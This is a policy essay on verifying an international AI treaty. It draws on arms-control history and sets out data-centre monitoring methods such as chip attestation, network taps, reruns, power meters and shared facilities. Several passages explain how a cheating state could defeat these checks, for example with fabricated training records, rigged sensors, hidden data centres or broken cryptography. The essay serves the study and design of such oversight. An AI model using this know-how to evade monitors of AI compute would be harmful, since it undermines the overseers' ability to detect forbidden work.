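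American companies could also challenge inspections in court. The Constitution protects businesses against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated industries, such as mining, but in 1993 lawyers were not sure that even chemical manufacturing qualified. AI companies face much less regulation, so a law implementing an AI treaty would probably have to provide for warrants or make consent to inspection a condition of buying chips.

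Finally, chemical companies helped write the rules because they thought a treaty was coming with or without them. AI companies have sometimes reasoned the same way. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (May 2026) reported that the leading laboratories were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". In July leading figures from the major developers asked for tools to pace AI research. But Trump has since promised not to limit the technology, and he told reporters in September that he saw little reason to cooperate with China while the United States was ahead. As long as that remains his policy, AI companies have less reason to help design inspections than the chemical industry had in 1978.

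## Making instruments and inspectors believable to both sides

Both sides have to trust a device that monitors an AI company's data centre. The foreign government that receives the readings will wonder whether somebody has rigged them, while the company and its own government will wonder whether the device is also collecting secrets.

Fear of hidden devices is well founded. In March 1985 CBS News reported that the Soviet secret police had been reading sensitive documents from the American embassy in Moscow (Maneki, *Learning from the Enemy*, 2012). The bugs were inside electric typewriters. According to Crypto Museum, American investigators removed and X-rayed every circuit board in the embassy's cipher machines, while a separate team with lower priority X-rayed the ordinary equipment, including the typewriters, and compared the images with known standards. The search worked because the investigators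 knew what a clean machine should look like inside.

### Authentication and certification

Arms control engineers distinguish authentication, which gives the verifying party confidence that a reading is genuine, from certification, which gives the host confidence that the device does only what the two sides agreed. Usage varies, and the UK government uses "equipment authentication" to cover both, which requires that both parties approve the equipment and that it be "incapable of acquiring sensitive information".

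Inspectors and their host may struggle to trust the same sensor, because only the side that supplies it knows how it works. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the observed country may inspect a visiting aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or provide the aircraft itself.

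The host will not let a sensor leave after it has measured something secret, because its memory might contain the secret. The inspectors therefore can't take it home to look for tampering, and have to check identical copies beforehand.

Suppose the two sides build 20 identical sensors. The inspectors choose ten at random to dismantle and pick one of the remaining ten for the measurement. If the host has secretly rigged one sensor, the inspectors have a 50% chance of dismantling it and only a 5% chance of using it. Rigging two raises the chance of discovery to 76% without making the host more likely to get a rigged sensor used undetected. The host can dismantle a few sensors too, to look for hidden transmitters. However, random selection does not protect against a trick in the design that all 20 share, so experts from both sides also have to understand and approve the design.

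### Showing only yes or no

Nuclear warheads are an extreme case, because the radiation that would prove an object is a warhead can also reveal its design. British and Norwegian scientists began working together on this problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so its inspectors could not be allowed to learn anything that would help in making one.

Their solution was an information barrier, which Hoibraten (2011) describes as a system that takes data from a measuring device and gives only a pass or fail against criteria set in advance. In this case the detector recorded gamma rays, the electronics checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes met the agreed criterion, and the inspectors saw only the pass or fail result.

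The scientists kept the system as simple as they could and used cheap commercial components, which are easier to examine than custom ones. It ran on batteries, which removed the need for a power cable that could have carried signals out. Each country built a prototype from the same design, and both had their first field test in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway, according to the UK government (2010). The Norwegians played a nuclear state, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They swapped roles the following year.

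A pass proves only that the object met the criterion. A lump of plutonium with the right isotopes would pass even if it had never been in a warhead, so inspectors also need to follow the object from the missile to the detector. Hoibraten adds that an information barrier is only as good as the trust the parties place in it. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, a report on the work from 2010 to 2015, describes six exercises held with King's College London to study what makes inspectors confident. The participants came from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States.

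A data centre monitor could work the same way. It could report that the unexplained chip-hours were below the limit without revealing what the company had done with the rest.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists tested whether rivals could run monitoring equipment together. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. In October 1985, as Cochran and his co-authors later recalled, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around its main test site.

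In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and it raised about $1 million in three weeks. Cochran (1987), who worked for the NRDC, reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the first station opened on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. American seismologists worked there in rotating pairs alongside Soviet colleagues, so each side could see what the other was doing with the instruments.

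The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, but it resumed in February 1987. From then on, a military official flew to each station a few days before a test to shut down and seal the instruments. Getting staff back to restart them was slow, and the stations were off about half the time. Cochran thought this did little harm. The project was meant to demonstrate how to detect secret tests, and the shutdowns gave the Americans formal notice of announced tests, which nobody outside the Soviet Union had received before.

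The stations could also help to settle the dispute over geology that lay behind the American accusations. Analysts estimate the size of an explosion from the formula

m = A + B log q + b.

Here m is the measured seismic magnitude and q is the explosive yield in kilotons. A and B are constants that analysts estimate from past explosions of known size. The disputed correction, b, is needed because hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves.

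Suppose B is 0.75 and the true correction is 0.3. An analyst who leaves out the correction will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a lawful test of 140 kilotons will look like one of about 350. With half the correction, it will still look like one of about 220. In 1977 the scientific advisers to the US Air Force's monitoring centre chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

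The new stations offered a way to measure the correction. Seismic waves weaken by the same amount whichever way they travel, and the US government knew the size of its own explosions in Nevada. Signals from those explosions recorded in Kazakhstan therefore showed how much the path between the two sites weakened a wave. Cochran wrote in 1987 that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

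In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with showing that the accusations were mistaken and restarting the official talks. This is probably too generous, since Washington repeated the accusation in 1988. But the project did show that the Soviet government would tolerate foreign instruments near its test site.

The Reagan administration was less welcoming. When Soviet seismologists came to help choose sites for matching stations in Nevada, it limited their stay to seven days and barred them from visiting the sites unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. The seismologists refused, so the two teams, working in California, chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

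### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

Soviet scientists objected that this would not work against a cheat, because the calculation depends on the bomb's exact position and the properties of the surrounding rock, which the host knows best. Van der Vink and Paine report that for a bomb of about 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Moscow preferred seismic measurements. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that in December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at each other's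 test sites.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists present. According to press reports collected by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation. Distant Soviet seismometers measured 140. The US government said the test had been within the limit, which was entirely possible because CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. A 140-kiloton explosion could therefore produce any reading from about 108 to 182. American officials readily accepted this explanation for their own test, though they had accused Moscow of violations based on similarly uncertain readings.

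The second explosion followed in Kazakhstan in September. The experiment showed that each side could bring equipment to the other's most secret site, take measurements and leave without incident. It did not show that either method was clearly better, and the Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

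Some participants valued the human contact more than the data. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Experts who know each other can resolve a strange reading more quickly, but a treaty should not depend on their staying on good terms.

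Van der Vink and Paine judge the episode more harshly. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled next to the bomb in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be useless for verifying a complete test ban. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations promoted it partly to delay such a ban. Paine worked for the NRDC, which campaigned for a ban, but the article also quotes Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed one. Gaffney wrote in 1988 that officials who shared his view regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues". Governments negotiating over AI could likewise delay a stricter agreement by insisting on an instrument that works only for the mildest one.

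### Whose inspectors?

Governments tend to believe instruments that their own people install and read. The 1990 rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty had each government choose its own nationals to measure the other's explosions. This makes the findings credible to the verifying government, but the host will treat every visitor as a possible spy.

An international agency can reduce that fear if it really controls its staff. The CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, many of whose members were on loan from governments. The commission that replaced them in 1999 employed its inspectors directly. But a government that relies on an agency has to trust the agency's competence and independence, and may have to wait for its report while a forbidden training run continues.

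*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a third country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to check China, and on China to check the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. That interest is a good reason to expect that neither would overlook a violation, but it does little to make their accusations believable, since each would also benefit from inventing or exaggerating one.

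A mixture may work best for AI, with an international agency owning and running the equipment, and American and Chinese experts entitled to examine it and see the same results at the same time. Nationality also matters less when software does the inspecting. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that both sides can check every byte of a program and confirm that it keeps nothing it shouldn't, whereas a human inspector may remember anything he sees. But people still have to confirm that the machine is running the program they approved.

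### Six ways to check a data centre

Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, divide AI verification into four claims to check: that companies have described their declared computing accurately, that this computing obeys the rules, that the declared data centres have not run other large, undeclared jobs, and that there are no large hidden data centres.

A cheat needs to get past only the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of exposing a lie about any of the first three claims but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheat will build one, and the whole system is only about 20% reliable. Baker and colleagues therefore look for methods that could cover all four claims and find six, which they call layers.

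| Layer | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Basic versions exist, but secure ones may need new chips | Flaws in finished chips are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips match the declared work | Need development, and the strongest need redesigned hardware | Encrypted traffic is unreadable without the key |
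| Analog sensors | Whether power use and heat match the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unfinished | Too imprecise to catch small violations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in a cover story | Could start soon | Staff may lie well |
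| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The chip features depend on attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a record of what it ran. Used well, this could be the most precise layer, because the evidence comes from the chip that did the work. But inspectors would have to trust that chip, which is the most complicated machine on site.

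Network taps and analog sensors monitor the chips from outside. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers, and a sensor measures a physical quantity such as power draw. Inspectors could also check a company's account of its work by rerunning random pieces of that work on computers they trust. If a company falsified 50 of the 1,000 segments in its record of a training run, inspectors who reran 60 segments chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the false ones. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might fabricate records that pass such a test without doing the work, and that blocking this requires further tests.

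Reruns show only that the declared work took place, so inspectors also need to know how much computing the data centre did in total. They could estimate this from power meters, but these need calibrating, just as seismometers do. For a data centre that can supply 7.2 million chip-hours a month, a 5% error in the estimate amounts to 360,000 chip-hours. If the errors at 25 such sites are independent, they partly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 1.8 million chip-hours in the total. But if everyone uses the same faulty formula for converting power into computing, the errors add up to 9 million. An error that large could hide a forbidden run of 5 million chip-hours, or make an honest country appear to be hiding one.

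The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. With a hand-picked team of 20, it would be only 18%. A government intent on cheating would choose such a team and watch it closely, and small teams will become more practical as AI becomes able to do more of the research.

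Baker and colleagues suggest some ways to make whistleblowing easier. Employees could confidentially see parts of their employer's declarations, so that they would recognise a lie. Regular in-person meetings with the verifying party would make it harder for a government to cut employees off. Verifiers would have to keep their questions narrow, or the programme would become a way to recruit spies.

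Several layers of verification are much stronger than one, provided that they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each miss half of all violations would together miss only one in eight if they were independent, but still half if a single trick defeated all of them. Combining human and technical methods makes a shared failure less likely, because tampering with technology usually requires accomplices. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design.

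Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon after an agreement, since they need no new hardware. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to evade until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially.

### A data centre that both sides control

Rerunning a company's work means giving someone its training methods, data and model weights. Harack and colleagues propose rerunning the work in a mutually verified data centre, a separate facility whose equipment and software both sides have checked.

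1. While the company's chips are working, a trusted device records cryptographic commitments, short digital fingerprints of the data and results. Nobody should be able to reconstruct the data from a fingerprint, or find different data that match it.
2. The verifying party receives the fingerprints but not the data.
3. Later, the company brings the data for a selected part of the work to the shared facility.
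4. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, rerun the work and apply the agreed tests.
5. Only the result leaves the building, and the computers erase the rest.

The facility can also protect the verifying party's secrets, such as its test questions. Questions that test whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a company that saw them beforehand could train its model to pass the test.

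Baker and colleagues describe how the two parties could share control of a similar facility. The verifying party supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The host controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals, checks people for storage devices as they leave and limits how much information goes out. If only 1,000 bits could leave each day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 20 million years. A short secret, such as an important training setting, could still fit within one day's limit, so the host would want to check the content of the messages as well as their length.

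This is an information barrier on a much larger scale. The facility might be easier to build than the trustworthy devices that the scheme also needs in every monitored data centre. Those devices are necessary because a company that could produce its own fingerprints might fingerprint a harmless run while its chips did something else. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about AI in weapons. They expect only limited verification there even after five years of work, the time they think data centres need.

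### Chips that neither side trusts

American and Chinese officials already suspect each other's hardware. American regulators stopped approving new telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 2022 on national security grounds. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

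A verification system built into chips would make these suspicions worse. If Huawei's chips signed records of their activity, American officials would have to wonder whether Huawei had designed them to falsify those records. Chinese officials would worry more about being cut off, because some proposals include chips that block forbidden work, and whoever controls the permissions could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host's own chips could issue the permissions while the verifying party only watched. The verifying party then couldn't shut down the host's data centres, but it also couldn't stop a violation remotely.

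Accidental flaws are as much of a problem as deliberate ones. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protections of a certified Intel security module. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the features that Intel and its competitor AMD use to protect computations and confirm what software is running. A government could spend far more than a student on finding such flaws. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023 alone.

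It is easier to leave the AI chips untrusted and build trust in small monitoring devices, which can be slow and simple, whereas makers of AI chips want speed and early release. Both sides could approve an open design, watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take random ones apart, as in the example of the 20 sensors.

Even so, rerunning Chinese work would be awkward if it was written for Huawei chips that Americans didn't trust. The Chinese developer could convert the code to run on American chips, though small differences in the results would then be normal. Trusted computers could also imitate the Huawei chips, but this would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the work normally, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

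Bucknall and colleagues think verification is one of the better subjects for rivals to research together, but they warn that a partner could put a backdoor into jointly built infrastructure. If each country built its own devices from a shared design, as Britain and Norway did, neither would depend on the other's factory. Both would still have to check the design for subtle weaknesses.

### Cryptography after the discoveries of 2026

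Fingerprints and signed records are only as reliable as the mathematics behind them, and AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had told the US government about them and restricted access to the findings.

The harm to a treaty would depend on which cryptographic protection failed. If a country could forge signatures, it could invent records for its chips, and if it could find two sets of data with the same fingerprint, it could run one and show inspectors the other. Both failures would hurt the verifying party, but only once the weakness became usable. Broken encryption would hurt the inspected party and could expose secrets from years earlier, because a rival could then read any encrypted model weights it had stored.

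Keeping such weaknesses secret is sensible when publishing them would endanger the public, but it also makes suspicion between the two sides harder to dispel. When American experts recommend a cryptographic method to their Chinese counterparts, the Chinese have to ask whether the Americans privately know how to break it, and the Americans have to ask the same about Chinese recommendations.

Negotiators can reduce some of these risks. Devices could fingerprint the same data with two unrelated methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat both at once. The treaty could include a quick procedure for replacing a method that fails. Most usefully, sensitive data could stay inside guarded buildings, where a rival cannot copy them even in encrypted form. In April 2026, before these discoveries, Harack already thought that confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data while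 a program uses them, was good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

AI has greatly reduced the work needed for another kind of mathematical assurance, formal verification. Somebody writes a proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks every step. Proving the security of the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries.

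These proofs suit rivals unusually well because nobody has to trust their author. An American model could write a proof about the software in an inspection device, and Chinese engineers could check it on their own computers with a program they had examined themselves. The British and Norwegian scientists had to keep their information barrier very simple so that people could understand all of it. If proofs were easy to produce, the software could do more and both sides could still check it.

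But a proof covers only the claims it states. If its writers prove that a device never transmits the model weights but forget about the training data, the proof will be correct but the device may still leak that data. A proof about software also can't show that a chip follows its instructions, or that nobody has added a radio to the circuit board. The developments of 2026 therefore strengthen the case for proven software inside inspection devices and weaken the case for letting secrets leave a building under encryption alone. They also make physical checks of hardware more important, because proofs, though now easier to produce, do little to replace them.

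### The first pilots

A few organisations have started testing this equipment. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a demonstration in which each party could inspect the code before it ran on the others' private data. Harack thinks the method could be used widely today. However, all three organisations wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it did little to test whether the method can withstand cheating.

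Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two hardware pilots under way in 2026. Amodo, an engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and building a system to rerun parts of the chips' computations. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a computer's memory, which could help show that no hidden program remains.

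Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put monitoring equipment on racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the equipment. The attackers have technical authority over the test plan and publish the results, including failures. A good result is more believable because the company cannot choose only the attacks it expects its equipment to survive.

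Amodo's account describes the design of the two pilots but gives no measured detection rates, and it mentions no Chinese participants. A Chinese official would have little reason to rely on a test in which Western engineers attacked Western equipment. Amodo cites the 1988 experiment as an inspiration, and governments could copy it quite closely. An American data centre and a Chinese one could each run a harmless job whose exact size only the host knew. Visiting engineers would estimate the size with their own meters, as the Soviet scientists did in Nevada, and the host would then reveal the answer. Both sides would learn how large the errors in their estimates were before either had a reason to call an error a violation.

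## Winning legislatures and citizens

Engineers from both sides may come to trust a sensor, but the treaty that depends on it still needs ratification, the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding on a state. In the United States, this requires approval by two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 out of 100 can block it. Hardly any senators will have examined the sensor, and the citizens they represent will know even less about it.

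### What the public knows and wants

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf surveyed 1,000 American adults in autumn 2023 about New START, which was then still in force (*Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, 2024). Only 15% knew what the treaty dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Once the researchers had explained it, 94% called it important for American security. 86% wanted talks with Russia on new treaties, and 88% wanted them with China. Support for talks with each country was at least 84% among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

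Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), which covers 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, lists cheating as the leading objection to a treaty with Russia. Asked for the most compelling argument against a new treaty, 29% chose the risk that Russia would cheat and 39% chose the risk that China would. Yet more than 85% of respondents wanted a treaty, so most people apparently want an agreement even though they expect that a rival may cheat.

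Later polls give similar results, but the wording matters. NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reports that 91% of Americans, including 89% of Trump voters, supported caps on the American and Russian arsenals. NTI, which was campaigning for caps, helped to commission the poll. In March 2026, Verasight's *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* found 40% in favour of a larger American arsenal and 32% against, in response to a question that mentioned China's rapid build-up. Someone could consistently want a mutual cap and, failing that, more weapons, but politicians on either side could cite one of these polls to claim public support.

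People who know little about a subject often adopt the stated opinions of politicians or experts they trust, which political scientists call elite cues. Wojtowicz and Smeltz's *Americans and Russians Agree* reports that in February 2019, when the United States was leaving the INF Treaty, 87% of Americans and 74% of Russians favoured an agreement to limit nuclear weapons. But only 54% of Americans opposed leaving the INF Treaty, and opinion split along party lines. That month the University of Maryland gave another sample arguments on both sides before asking about the treaty. Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that 66% then preferred to stay in it and work with Russia on the dispute, including 55% of Republicans. The two surveys asked different questions, so the arguments may explain only part of the difference.

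Experiments give better evidence because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In *Antinormative messaging group cues and nuclear ban treaty*, Herzog and Baron tested how 1,219 Americans responded to criticisms of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Official criticism of the treaty's security effects or institutions raised opposition the most.

Kwong (2024), in *Messaging and the Bomb*, came closest to testing arguments about verification. In January 2022 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The respondents were divided into four groups, and each group then read arguments for and against the deal on a single theme and answered again. In the group that read about trust, including whether Iran was trustworthy and whether the IAEA could verify its conduct, support fell by 7 percentage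 points. It fell by 8 points in the group that read about the deal's general merits, 9 in the security group and 4 in the alliances group. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

In the trust group, 10% of the original opponents became supporters, more than in any other group. Kwong suggests that the arguments about verification were relatively strong. But each group had only about 250 people, and only some of them originally opposed the deal, so very few people switched.

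None of these studies isolates the effect of verification. The University of Maryland told people that New START included 18 inspections a year for each side, and 82% wanted to extend the treaty, but the university did not ask anyone about the same treaty without inspections. A proper test would describe the same AI treaty to everyone and vary only how it is verified. If 75% supported the treaty with annual visits and 80% supported it with continuous monitoring, researchers would need about 1,100 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

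### Why senators listen to hawks

Senators also rely on people they trust. During the debate over SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, Senator Lawton Chiles complained that the subject "hurts your head" and that most senators looked around for a colleague who understood it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain with a model why the most persuasive colleague is usually a hawk, somebody who puts military strength first. In their model, a politician judges military spending by the formula

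(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f).

Here m is the share of national resources that the politician's country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about relative strength. The first term is the share left for everything else. Suppose both countries spend 9% and a treaty would cut both to 6%. A dove with g at 0.25 and a hawk with g at 0.49 would value the outcomes as follows.

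| Outcome | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.035 | 1.155 |
| Both countries cut | 1.065 | 1.185 |
| The rival cheats and only their own country cuts | 1.040 | 1.136 |

Hawkish and dovish presidents both like a treaty that the rival honours. A dove would prefer to sign even if the rival were going to cheat, because the dove wanted to spend less anyway, but a hawk would not. A hawkish president's signature is therefore much stronger evidence than a dovish president's that somebody who has seen the intelligence expects the rival to comply.

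In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that this advantage depends on elections. Mikhail Gorbachev could act as a dove because Soviet voters could not remove him, and his eagerness to cooperate made him an appealing partner for Ronald Reagan. Goldfien tests the theory on two successful pairs of leaders, Reagan with Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat, so he can't show how often such pairs fail. If he is right, public suspicion would be a bigger obstacle to an AI treaty in the United States than in China.

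Reagan's favourite slogan, "trust but verify", makes most sense as an argument to Americans. It is a Russian proverb he learned from the writer Suzanne Massie, and he used it so often that Gorbachev teased him about it when they signed the INF Treaty. The Soviet negotiators gained nothing from hearing it, but it let American voters support the treaty without changing their minds about the Soviet Union, and it suited a president who had built his career on distrusting Moscow.

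The slogan also gave people a reason to ask how good the verification was. Shortly before the signing, the House Intelligence Committee concluded that American monitoring could not establish some important facts with high confidence, including how many missiles the Soviets had in storage (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*).

### Four treaties in the Senate

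A dovish president can make up for the disadvantage by persuading a respected hawk to endorse the treaty, usually in return for more spending on weapons it doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. Four treaties show how much verification mattered compared with such concessions.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
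| SALT II (signed 1979) | None | – | – |
| INF Treaty (1988) | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 74–26 | 100% | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1999) | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |

President Jimmy Carter relied on national technical means to verify SALT II, but in early 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had monitored Soviet missile tests. The CIA estimated that replacing them fully could take up to five years. Time's *Spies in the Sky* quotes Senator Joseph Biden's prediction that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the Senate.

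The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made its own assessment. Its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) rates confidence in monitoring most numerical limits as high or fairly high. Limits on the quality of weapons were harder to monitor, and confidence was low for a few provisions. The committee also found that the United States could monitor Soviet forces better with the treaty, because without it Moscow could hide anything it chose. The White House announced in a statement, archived by the American Presidency Project, that the question of verification had been "satisfactorily resolved".

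Some senators disagreed. John Glenn wanted the Soviet Union to stop interfering with American monitoring of radio signals from its test missiles, but his colleagues on the Foreign Relations Committee voted him down in a secret session, according to *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*. Barry Goldwater, by contrast, told Aviation Week & Space Technology in *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* that the treaty was adequately verifiable, but that he would still vote against it. His opinion on monitoring was especially credible because he opposed the treaty.

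Carter most needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat with a reputation for knowing military affairs. Nunn had some concerns about verification, but in return for his support he wanted a real increase of 4 to 5% in the defence budget, against the 3% that Carter had proposed. Carter offered about 4% in December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved the treaty in August. That cannot be proved. But by autumn doubts about monitoring had eased while doubts about Soviet intentions grew, so verification probably did not decide the outcome.

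Reagan could offer the Senate an INF Treaty with on-site inspections. One American official recalled in ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016) that they were the most stringent ever, though "obviously not perfect". Senate leaders still postponed the treaty debate in May 1988 because of four problems, including signs that the Soviet Union interpreted some inspection terms differently from the United States, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *INF Pact Debate Put Off in Jolt to Summit Hopes*.

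Members of the Intelligence Committee then helped officials draft the American position on the disputed terms, according to the *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1989). The administration also agreed to pay for better technical monitoring. Secretary of State George Shultz announced within days that he had settled the disputes with the Soviets. A return to negotiations in Geneva won Nunn's vote, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2012).

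Senator Jesse Helms wanted to delay the INF Treaty until the president certified that Soviet missile figures were accurate. Senators set his proposal aside by 81 votes to 13 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*). By the last week of debate, both sides expected at least 90 votes in favour of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The Senate's scrutiny improved the treaty's wording and the monitoring budget, but the treaty would almost certainly have passed without it.

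President Bill Clinton's officials admitted they could not promise to detect every small violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They argued that the United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons, so it would give up little by joining and would gain the right to have other countries inspected. Former President George H. W. Bush and the retired general Colin Powell supported the treaty, while several former defence secretaries opposed it. Bob Dole, whose doubts had helped stop a vote in 1996, endorsed it the day before the Senate voted.

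The Senate attached 28 conditions. One required search warrants when a site's owner refused an inspection. Another barred the government from letting samples leave the country for analysis, and any other member could cite this as a reason to keep its own samples at home. Senators struck out five stricter conditions, including one that would have delayed ratification until the president certified that the treaty was effectively verifiable. Most senators therefore knowingly accepted imperfect verification, and the endorsements and conditions made this easier for Republicans.

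Supporters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, pointed to a planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty. Opponents, including six former defence secretaries, replied that a very small test, or one muffled by a large underground cavern, might escape detection. They also doubted that the United States could keep its own weapons reliable without testing them, a problem that monitoring other countries could not solve.

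Republican leaders held the vote less than two weeks after scheduling it. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement. Richard Lugar, one of the Republicans most committed to arms control, gave both verification and the reliability of American weapons as reasons for voting no. Verification mattered more here than in the other three cases, but better sensors alone would probably not have won the 19 more votes the treaty needed.

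A treaty with stronger verification can still win fewer votes, as two later US treaties with Russia show. In 2002 George W. Bush signed a treaty on long-range warheads that had no inspection system of its own, which Senator John Kerry called a "gaping hole". No senator voted against it. Barack Obama's New START had similar limits and its own new inspections, but 26 senators voted against it, even after he had promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons. Relations with Russia had worsened in the meantime, which explains some of the difference.

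Negotiators of an AI treaty should expect to make concessions to win legislators' votes, as well as explain the sensors used for verification. A senator worried about China might ask for more spending on cyber defence or on military computing. More military computing could defeat the purpose of a treaty that limits compute, and it would give Beijing a good reason to reconsider the agreement.

### Fair treatment and O'Neill's objection

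Citizens may also accept a treaty because they think its rules are legitimate, meaning that whoever makes and applies them has a right to do so. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler used interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents to study why people accept decisions by police and courts. Those who thought the procedure fair were more willing to accept the result, even when it went against them. Traffic stops are very different from arms control, and his evidence is largely correlational, but researchers have found similar patterns in workplaces and courts elsewhere.

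Fair procedure in an AI treaty would mean that inspectors choose data centres by published rules and that operators can answer a suspicion before anyone makes it public. The burdens would also have to be equal. People in a town that loses jobs when a data centre closes will want to know that the same limits apply in China and to their own government's laboratories.

People accept rules more readily if someone has listened to them first. Senators who had helped to write the INF inspection terms had a stake in defending them. University researchers, hospitals that use AI and data centre workers could help shape an AI treaty, as chemical companies did with the ban on chemical weapons. They would need to be consulted early enough to change the text, because people soon notice when the document they are being asked about is already finished.

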